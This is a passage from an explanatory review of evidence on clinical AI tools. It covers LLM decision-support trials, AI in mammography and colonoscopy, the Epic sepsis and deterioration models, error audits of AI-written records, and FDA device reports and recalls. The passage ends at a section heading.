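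Measuring patient outcomes avoids these problems but has others. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between measuring effects that researchers can clearly attribute to the LLM and measuring outcomes that matter more to patients, such as deaths, but depend on many other things. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's account that many conditions in primary care get better on their own. A clinician can therefore make a much better decision without changing the outcome.

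Judging care by whether patients later seek care elsewhere can make bad care look better. In the 2025 Kenyan study, 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Patients who wanted an antibiotic and got one may have been satisfied whether they needed it or not. A tool that stopped unnecessary prescriptions could then look harmful because more patients would seek care elsewhere.

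The physician's examination and the laboratory test are useful intermediate measures. They provide information that doesn't come from the health worker's notes, and they give a result for every patient tested rather than only for the 2% whose treatment fails. They show whether a plan suits the patient, but not whether following it would have made the patient healthier.

### Would a newer model do better?

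Supporters can fairly reply that the studies tested early versions and measured outcomes too rare to show a difference. Bilal Mateen, a senior researcher on the Kenyan trial, told NPR that the trial would have needed about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. It used GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time and expect newer versions to reason better. They also suggest that AI Consult might do more good in clinics with lower standards than Penda's.

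The Nigerian study gives little support to that last suggestion, since the health workers' original plans had plenty of room for improvement but got only slightly better. A stronger model would probably have helped there, because so many of the LLM's suggestions conflicted with the physician's plan. In Kenya the panel already approved 92% of the red alerts, so better advice in those alerts could help only a little. A stronger model would have to help mainly by catching the errors that now get a green tick. It would also have to be fast. Penda chose GPT-4o over slower models that reason at greater length because clinicians ignore advice that arrives after they have made up their minds.

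The newer field studies do not yet settle whether these tools make care safer. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (2026) reports on 550 newborns in rural Kenya. Experts judged 75% of the LLM's recommendations correct and another 15% partly correct, but these ratings again measure the quality of the advice, not the babies' outcomes. In a hospital emergency department, *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* found that staff could integrate such a tool safely but used it progressively less over four weeks. Penda had a similar experience until its managers began coaching clinicians and tracking their unresolved alerts, work that would still be needed with a better model.

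## Observational studies of AI tools in routine use

Trials last for weeks or months, but hospitals use a tool for years, often without the training and supervision that come with a trial. Researchers who study this routine use usually can't randomly assign who gets the AI. They compare clinicians who use it with clinicians who don't, or one hospital before and after it adopted the tool, and try to estimate how much of the difference the AI caused.

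### Computer-aided detection in US mammography

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection program for mammograms in 1998. In 2002 Medicare began paying clinics extra for using one. Radiologists were soon using them on most American screening mammograms, at a cost of more than $400 million a year, although there was little evidence that the programs helped.

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) used cancer registries to identify which of 625,625 mammograms, taken at 66 facilities from 2003 to 2009, were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year. Radiologists found 85.3% of the cancers when they used computer-aided detection and 87.3% when they did not. Specificity was almost the same (91.6% with the software and 91.4% without).

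The two-point difference in sensitivity could be due to chance or to selection, meaning that the mammograms read with the software differed from the others for reasons unrelated to it. For example, each clinic decided whether to buy the software, and clinics with specialist breast radiologists may have seen less need for it.

To reduce this problem, the researchers looked separately at the 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software. Their odds of finding a cancer were 47% lower with it. A radiologist who finds 87% of cancers unaided would therefore find about 78% with the software, with a confidence interval of 67% to 87%. Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in ability between radiologists, but a radiologist may have used the software at one clinic and worked without it at another, with different patients.

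The study is therefore weak evidence that the software made radiologists worse, but good evidence that it brought no large benefit. It was published 13 years after Medicare started paying for the software. In the period it covers, radiologists read only a fifth of the mammograms without the software, so researchers were already running short of comparison clinics.

### AI in the German screening programme

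The largest study of modern AI in routine screening is more favourable. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, in which 119 radiologists at 12 German sites screened 461,818 women between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and each could use either ordinary viewing software or a viewer with AI. PRAIM therefore tested AI added to two readers, whereas in the MASAI trial AI mostly replaced one reader.

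The AI tagged about 57% of examinations as normal and picked out the most suspicious 1.5% for what its makers call a safety net. The radiologist read these examinations without any marks from the AI. If the radiologist judged one normal, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts. They changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists had little reason to start dismissing the alerts, because there was one cancer diagnosis for every 11 alerts and the alerts appeared in fewer than one examination in 100. Radiologists also could not use the marks as a substitute for searching, because the alert came only after they had made a decision.

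Radiologists would probably have found some of these 204 cancers without AI, although Eisemann and colleagues write that they would have missed all of them. For 59% of the women in the AI group, one of the two radiologists worked without AI and might have flagged the same cancer.

The "normal" tag carries the opposite risk, that radiologists may read less thoroughly and miss cancers. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a safety-net alert. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 tagged examinations. In the control group, where neither radiologist reported with the AI viewer, they found 25 cancers in 107,164 examinations that the AI had also classed as normal. At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36. Chance could just about explain this shortfall. Differences between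 sites or less thorough reading of tagged examinations could also explain it. Even if the tag caused the whole shortfall, the loss would be about 16 cancers, far fewer than radiologists found after safety-net alerts.

The overall comparison is harder to interpret because the radiologists chose when to use the AI and could see its tag before choosing. Some read the examinations tagged as normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. This left the control group with more of the suspicious examinations. The researchers had not expected this imbalance and had to change their analysis plan.

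| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations the AI classed as normal | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

For the adjusted figures, the researchers estimated how likely each examination was to be in the AI group, given the pair of radiologists and the AI's classification. They gave most weight to examinations that could easily have been in either group. This weighting more than doubled the apparent gain in cancers found, from 8% to 17.6%, and turned a 16% increase in recalls into a small decrease. The AI group had more normal-looking examinations, so the classifications cannot explain its higher raw recall rate. More likely, the radiologists who used AI most often also tended to recall more women.

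PRAIM's finding that AI raised detection without raising recalls depends on the adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues checked the adjustment by repeating the analysis with a made-up intervention that should have had no effect, and the difference was close to zero (0.8%). But the confidence interval ran from about −10% to +12%, so the check does not rule out some remaining bias. Vara, the company that makes the AI, employs some of the paper's authors.

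PRAIM found one extra cancer per 1,000 women with AI, but in situ cancers, which are more likely to be overdiagnosed, made up 0.6 of that increase, and the rise in invasive cancers could have been due to chance. The paper does not yet report interval cancers, so it cannot show whether the extra detections spared women a later diagnosis. PRAIM's detection results are consistent with MASAI's, and they suggest that showing an alert after the radiologist's decision avoids much of the trouble with the older programs, but the study provides little evidence on whether women are better off.

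### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that each hour's delay in treatment raises mortality by 4%. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes the medical record software used in many US hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

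In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on more than 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model 1. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. It flagged some sepsis patients whom clinicians had been slow to treat, but they made up only 7% of all sepsis patients, so the model added little to what clinicians already noticed.

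Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital has to do before switching the model on. But results elsewhere also varied widely, from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. One likely reason is that the model counted antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a warning at that point comes too late to help.

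Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that each hospital can train on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four health systems. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

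| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over clinicians, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the original at every site. The original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. The second row shows why a hospital cannot use another hospital's threshold. Emory's threshold would miss many more cases at Michigan, and Michigan's would give Emory's staff an overwhelming number of false alarms.

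The last row matters as much as the first. The model gives unreliable scores in the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30% of cases, so the model's 60% sensitivity there means it caught about 42% of all sepsis cases. Clinicians have to find the rest without its help.

False alarms remained common. Staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to catch one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate.

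The definition of sepsis also hides some errors. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken cultures and given antibiotics, so a case that everyone missed is not counted as an error. And if an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a doubtful case, the alert can be counted as correct even if the patient did not have sepsis. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version came into use, which suggests that this effect was small.

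They did not measure whether patients did better, and accuracy is an imperfect guide to that. Even a mediocre model can help if someone is assigned to respond to its warnings. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), an earlier randomised trial at MetroHealth, tested warnings from the original model in the emergency department. The warnings went to a pharmacist as well as the treating staff, and patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0.

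### Deterioration alerts and response teams

A 2026 study by Nahass and colleagues makes the same point on a larger scale with another Epic score, the Deterioration Index, which uses vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age to find patients who are getting worse. RWJBarnabas Health introduced it at 11 hospitals in New Jersey. According to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026), a score above 60 automatically notified the hospital's rapid response team on their mobile devices, so nobody had to notice the score and decide to call.

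The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* reports that the share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and that the odds of death fell by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk. Without that adjustment, the odds fell by 24%, so measured differences between patients account for about a quarter of the improvement, and unmeasured differences may account for more.

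A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes made over the same period. Here the hospitals had also trained their staff and made them more aware of deterioration. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the researchers attribute the lower mortality to the combination of training, alerts and response teams. This is not a problem for a hospital that plans to adopt all three, but a hospital that installs only the score should not expect the same result.

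The high-risk group itself may also have changed. Once staff know that a score matters, they may record vital signs more often and catch brief peaks they would previously have missed. Suppose that 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients die. If closer monitoring adds 242 patients to the group, none of whom is in real danger, the death rate falls from 23.1% to 18.6% although the same 231 people die. Adjusting for risk removes some of this effect, but only if the adjustment captures how ill the added patients were.

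*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), an earlier Stanford study of 9,938 patients, avoided the problem of time trends by using a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The threshold was a score of 65, according to The Hospitalist. A patient who scores 66 is hardly sicker than one who scores 64, but only the first sets off the alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at 65 is probably due to the alert.

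The share of patients who needed a rapid response team, went to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert. This is better evidence of an effect than a before-and-after comparison, though it applies only to patients near the threshold. The measure also combines outcomes of very different importance. If the alert brings the patient's own doctor to the bedside, the response team may not be needed, and the combined rate would then fall even if the patient's illness took the same course.

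Uneven uptake causes a different kind of error. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a program raised alerts for 2,906 patients on general wards, and clinicians could ignore the alerts. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the 1,409 patients whom clinicians reassessed or treated within 24 hours and in 2.07% of the 1,497 whom they did not.

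But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had responded, would have been counted among the patients whose clinicians did not respond. The percentages correspond to about 15 arrests in the first group and 31 in the second. If about half of the 31 happened too soon for anyone to respond, the difference disappears. Clinicians may also have had reasons not to respond to some alerts, for example if a patient was dying and did not want further treatment. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that responding helped.

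Random assignment removes these difficulties. NEJM Journal Watch describes a randomized trial, in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, of an early warning program that looks for signs of deterioration in nurses' notes. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the program and 0.95% in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. The program's data reflect how closely nurses are watching a patient, so its warnings may reflect a nurse's concern as well as the patient's vital signs. The trial makes the improvement in New Jersey more plausible, but it tested a different tool.

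The sepsis and deterioration alerts also differ in how much work they create for each patient who needs help. Before the new system, nearly one in four high-risk patients in New Jersey died in hospital, so a team's visit to one of them was seldom unnecessary. A nurse who has to answer 30 sepsis alerts to find one case will soon have reason to doubt the next alert. Lowering the threshold finds more patients but produces more false alarms for each real case, and a hospital gains little from finding these patients if it has no team free to see them.

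### Colonoscopy after the arrival of AI

Drift can occur in how people work as well as in the tool. Bainbridge expected operators to lose skills they stopped practising, and the best-known sign of this in medicine comes from a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. They used it only on certain dates, so the same doctors still did some procedures without it. The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer), in the three months before and after the AI was introduced.

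| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without using it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, using it | 734 | 25.3% |

The third row matters as much as the fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, which got most of the attention. A comparison within the later period alone suggests that AI improves detection by about three points. But even with the AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. Across all procedures after the AI arrived, the detection rate was 24.0%.

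Budzyń and colleagues conclude that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, a randomised trial in which the same doctors perform procedures with and without AI compares AI with a weakened control group. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that one cannot judge this without checking whether the doctors in each trial's control group had used AI. That is right, but it is a reason to check the trials rather than to dismiss the concern.

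Critics have good reason to doubt that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study. The centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the computer scientist Venet Osmani suggests that doctors may have been busier and more tired. The mix of patients may also have changed. Adjusting for age and sex hardly altered the result, but the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in 37% of cases. The researchers also did not know how long doctors had spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou considers an important omission.

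The two centres with the highest detection rates before AI also had the largest falls, so the falls may just be a return to normal after an unusually good three months. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change. These are the growths most likely to become cancer, so if the fall in detection is real, doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous ones.

Osmani also asks whether someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, or might only have changed a habit. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who get reliable prompts may search less and pay more attention to other parts of the task. They recommend that hospitals schedule regular work without AI and measure performance both with and without it. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating.

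Sánchez found no direct evidence of lost skill in any other study, and later research has not confirmed the Polish result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and finally without it again. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

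| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse at finding polyps after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For experienced doctors, the result is compatible with between 24% lower and 12% higher odds of finding a polyp, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one (31% lower odds) is unlikely.

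The two studies are consistent, however, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors who get used to waiting for the AI's marks might search less well for as long as they keep using the tool, even on days without it, and recover once it is removed. Patients would still be at risk, because hospitals seldom remove a tool they have bought, and an outage would come while doctors still had the habit.

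*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a situation closer to the Polish one. At a Japanese centre with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, detection in the other rooms did not decline over three years. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors also gain experience in that time, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

The best evidence on the whole process comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, which put AI in 42 randomly selected facilities. In *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, Calafiore (2026) reports that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at these facilities and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 facilities without the devices. Without AI, detection would probably have changed by the same amount in both groups, so the gain is about 4.9 percentage points. Any loss of skill was too small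 to cancel the benefit while the AI was available, but the study does not show how the doctors would have done without it.

The veterans' hospitals, the Norwegian clinics and Zhou's hospital at Stanford all used GI Genius. At Stanford, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of colonoscopies with it and 41.8% without it, and the unit stopped using it. In Norway it helped only the less experienced doctors, while at the veterans' hospitals the gain did not depend on doctors' years since qualifying. The results may differ partly because of what each study counted. The Norwegian study excluded polyps under five millimetres, which critics say make up most of the extra polyps found with AI. If they are right, the veterans' hospitals may have found many more adenomas without preventing many more cancers, but their study did not follow patients long enough to tell.

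### When the tool itself drifts

A model can also become less accurate without any change to its software. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists the usual causes as changes in clinical practice, patients and the hospital's information systems. The repair is sometimes simple, for example when a new data format has scrambled one of the model's inputs.

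When COVID-19 reached the United States in 2020, hospitals postponed routine operations and filled with patients who had fever, fast breathing and low oxygen, much like patients with sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that daily alerts from the original Epic sepsis model rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off that April because so many of its alerts were spurious.

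*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a similar problem that researchers in England caught before it could affect anyone. Google's mammography AI had done well on 115,973 past examinations. When the researchers ran it in silent mode on 9,266 new cases at 12 screening sites, the new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the threshold at which the AI flagged an examination as suspicious.

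Michigan's drift was easy to notice because it produced too many alerts. If the patients had changed in a way that lowered their scores, staff would have seen fewer alerts, and the hospital would have had to compare the model's output with later diagnoses to find the missed cases. That comparison becomes harder once a tool guides care. When staff respond to an alert in time to prevent a patient from deteriorating, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records, so a useful tool can seem to be getting less accurate.

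## Error audits, incident reports and recalls

Detection rates and death rates can show whether a process has become better or worse, but they seldom show how a particular error escaped detection. Researchers learn that by checking documents line by line and studying individual incidents. AI-written records deserve especially close checking because later steps in care rely on them.

### Errors in AI-written records

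Epic sells an AI tool that summarizes a hospital patient's notes. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues audited it in a seven-hospital health system, and Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports their results. The researchers built an automated detector of invented content and ran it on 671 summaries containing 40,452 statements. It flagged 11.8% of the statements, about seven per summary.

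The audit is too imprecise to support Yesil Science's conclusion that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight clinical facts. The researchers compared the finished detector with physicians on only five summaries, and the detector and physicians disagreed on roughly nine of 295 statements. Assuming the detector was equally inaccurate elsewhere, the true rate would be nearer 9% if all nine were false alarms, or nearer 15% if all nine were fabrications it had missed. The account does not include the number of fabrications that could have harmed a patient or the number that the clinicians noticed.

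The tool also used an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Because hospital notes repeat one another a great deal, it may have captured more than 5.8% of the important information, but an allergy recorded only in an unread note will be missing from the summary. Of 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, 38% matched in meaning, so two doctors treating the same patient may read different accounts. About 46% of the clinicians surveyed felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification. Yesil Science takes this as a sign of distrust, but it also means that nearly half were willing to check very little.

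Clinician review seems to catch some kinds of error better than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department. For one group, staff assembled the discharge papers from standard templates. For the other, an LLM drafted the papers and a clinician reviewed them. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts in the analysis. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the LLM had added, but caught only six of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

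Doctors may notice an unsupported statement because they don't remember anything like it, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation looks familiar because it replaces something that was in the notes. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. In all, clinicians missed 20 of the 44 errors. The researchers rated no discrepancy in either group's final records as seriously consequential. This is reassuring, but finding no serious errors in 58 AI-drafted records is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

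There is less evidence about AI scribes, although they are already in wide use. Yesil (2026), in *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors*, reports on a *Lancet Digital Health* review of 52 studies, only four of which were randomised trials. Clinicians were consistently satisfied with the scribes, but few researchers had audited the notes for accuracy and almost none had graded the errors by harm. The audits found substantial error rates, and omissions were a recurring problem. Researchers also rarely described room noise or microphone position, both of which affect accuracy, so a clinic cannot easily tell whether a published result applies to its own rooms.

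Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, cites a test by MedStar Health, a US hospital group, in which 70% of scribe-written notes contained errors. Notes averaged 2.9 errors each, most commonly omissions. As Patel points out, a clinician can catch an omission only by remembering the whole visit and noticing what is missing. Most of these errors may be trivial, but if only one in 1,000 could cause permanent harm, a clinic that produced 100,000 notes a year would still have 290 such errors to catch.

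Raj Ratwani, who directs MedStar's centre for human factors, doubts that clinicians would catch AI errors. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), he describes simulations in which physicians answered patients' messages using AI drafts. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it.

A pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York supports the same conclusion. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested AI drafts of the discharge papers' account of the hospital stay. The pilot covered 100 admissions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI's text than of physicians' text, yet senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the summaries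 that started as AI drafts.

Hospitals can easily record how much clinicians edit drafts, but the amount of editing, whether heavy as in the children's trial or light as in New York, doesn't show what clinicians overlooked. Yesil recommends comparing the unedited draft with the final record. That would show which errors clinicians corrected, but an auditor also needs the original notes or a recording of the visit to find errors that appear in both.

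### Errors in clinicians' own records

A hospital that rejects AI drafts still has the mistakes clinicians make in their own. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* reports a comparison of discharge narratives written by an LLM and by physicians for 100 hospital stays. The LLM's narratives had more omissions and inaccuracies, but physicians were just as likely to include details that the record did not support. Some of those details may have been true, because a doctor can know things about a patient that aren't in the record. Reviewers had no overall preference.

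Two other studies are more favourable to AI. At Imperial College London, 12 doctors judged discharge summaries for 1,294 real hospital stays without knowing whether a clinician or AI had written them. They approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'. However, a doctor's willingness to sign a summary doesn't show that it is accurate, since the residents in New York were willing to leave inaccurate text unchanged.

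Stanford University (2026) reports that errors were rare in a pilot of its own summarising tool and that physicians felt less burnt out, although they saved only a modest amount of time. TechTarget adds that the pilot involved 11 hospital doctors over ten weeks. The doctors could choose whether to use each draft, so they could ignore bad ones.

Average harm scores can also be misleading. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues scored each error in summaries by earlier LLMs for potential harm, on a scale from 0 to 7. The mean was 0.57, but three errors scored 4 or more, and a score of 4 means potential for permanent harm. Those three errors matter more to a safety decision than the mean does. According to epocrates, a University of Edinburgh review recommends comparing the errors in AI drafts with those in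 human documentation. Few audits have done this, and without it a hospital cannot tell whether its records have become safer or only contain different kinds of errors.

### A navigation device before and after AI

Regulators rely more on reports filed after something has gone wrong than on audits, which actively look for errors. These reports are hard to interpret, as the case of one surgical device shows.

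The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. It had been on sale for about three years when its supplier Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning in 2021. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation that Tuoi Tre News published in full, counted the reports about TruDi that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received.

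| | Before AI (about three years) | After AI (about four years) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of malfunctions or adverse events | 8 | At least 100 |
| Patients reported injured | 1 | At least 10 |

Most of the later injuries allegedly happened after the system gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients have sued, and one claims in the suit that the product was "arguably safer" before the change. Acclarent denies the allegations, and Reuters could not verify them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says that the reports show only that a surgeon was using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the device or its AI with any injury.

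Integra is right that the reports cannot prove cause. The FDA itself warns that such reports often lack detail, that several may concern one incident, and that they cannot establish blame on their own. They also come without a count of operations. Suppose that surgeons had used TruDi 5,000 times before the change, which would give 1.6 reports per 1,000 operations. The later rate then depends entirely on how much more they used it afterwards:

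| Operations after AI was added (invented) | Reports per 1,000 operations |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 |
| 62,500 | 1.6 |
| 125,000 | 0.8 |

Increased use alone would explain the rise only if surgeons had used the device about nine times as often each year. That is possible for a product in its early years, but it is a large increase. People may also have become more willing to report problems after hearing about earlier ones.

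Even if the device did become less reliable, the AI may not be the reason. According to Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology*, the new software used machine learning for planning and navigation. Reuters says it identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and works out the shortest valid path between two points. Errors in locating an instrument have causes that predate the AI. UTHealth Houston's *Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2024) states that such systems should ideally be accurate to within a millimetre, but that the error in real operations seems to exceed 1.5 millimetres, and some surgeons report more than three.

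Some of the later reports may also concern a fault that Acclarent corrected in 2023, in which TruDi displayed the tips of certain curettes (scraping instruments) in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as a "software design change" and does not mention AI.

A hospital mainly needs to know whether the new version was worse than the old one, while a court has to decide whether the AI caused an injury. If the update that introduced the AI had also disrupted the display of instruments, patients would have been less safe even if the AI never made a mistake.

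Reports about other AI devices are just as hard to sort. Reuters found 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, but only 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. In 16 reports, Medtronic heart monitors had allegedly failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the other reports to data display problems and declined to explain each incident fully.

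### Recalls of AI devices

A recall is firmer evidence than a report because the manufacturer has accepted that something needs correcting. Recalls do not always involve returning the product. In 2023, for example, Acclarent asked hospitals to stop using the affected curettes with TruDi until they had installed new software.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found that 60 of them (6.3%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 for delays or loss of function. Another 27 were for physical or biochemical hazards, which probably had little to do with AI.

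Seventy-nine of the recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the figure reported for all devices cleared by the same route. That is a share of recalls, and only 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall in their first year. Many AI devices were also new, and a device on sale for 18 months cannot yet have had a recall in its fifth year. The early share would therefore look high even if AI devices failed no sooner than others.

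The link between recalls and clinical testing is more useful to a hospital. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) compared with devices that had it, after adjusting for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is similar enough to one already on sale. The earlier product need not contain AI, and the manufacturer need not test the new one prospectively on patients.

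They suggest that regulators require prospective evaluation, or let a clearance lapse if confirming data do not arrive. Their results support clinical testing in general more strongly than prospective testing in particular. Recalled devices averaged 3.4 recalls each if they had no reported validation, 1.9 if the manufacturer had tested them on old data and 2.0 if it had run a prospective trial. Companies that skip testing may also be less careful in other ways, so requiring a test might not remove the whole difference.

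Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch quickly. Another possibility is that these companies sell more units, so more people can discover a fault.

The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. But *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) also found more recalls among devices with missing information on clinical studies. It covered 903 FDA-authorised devices, many of which must have been in the earlier study too, so its finding is only partly independent.

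### Why AI incidents are undercounted

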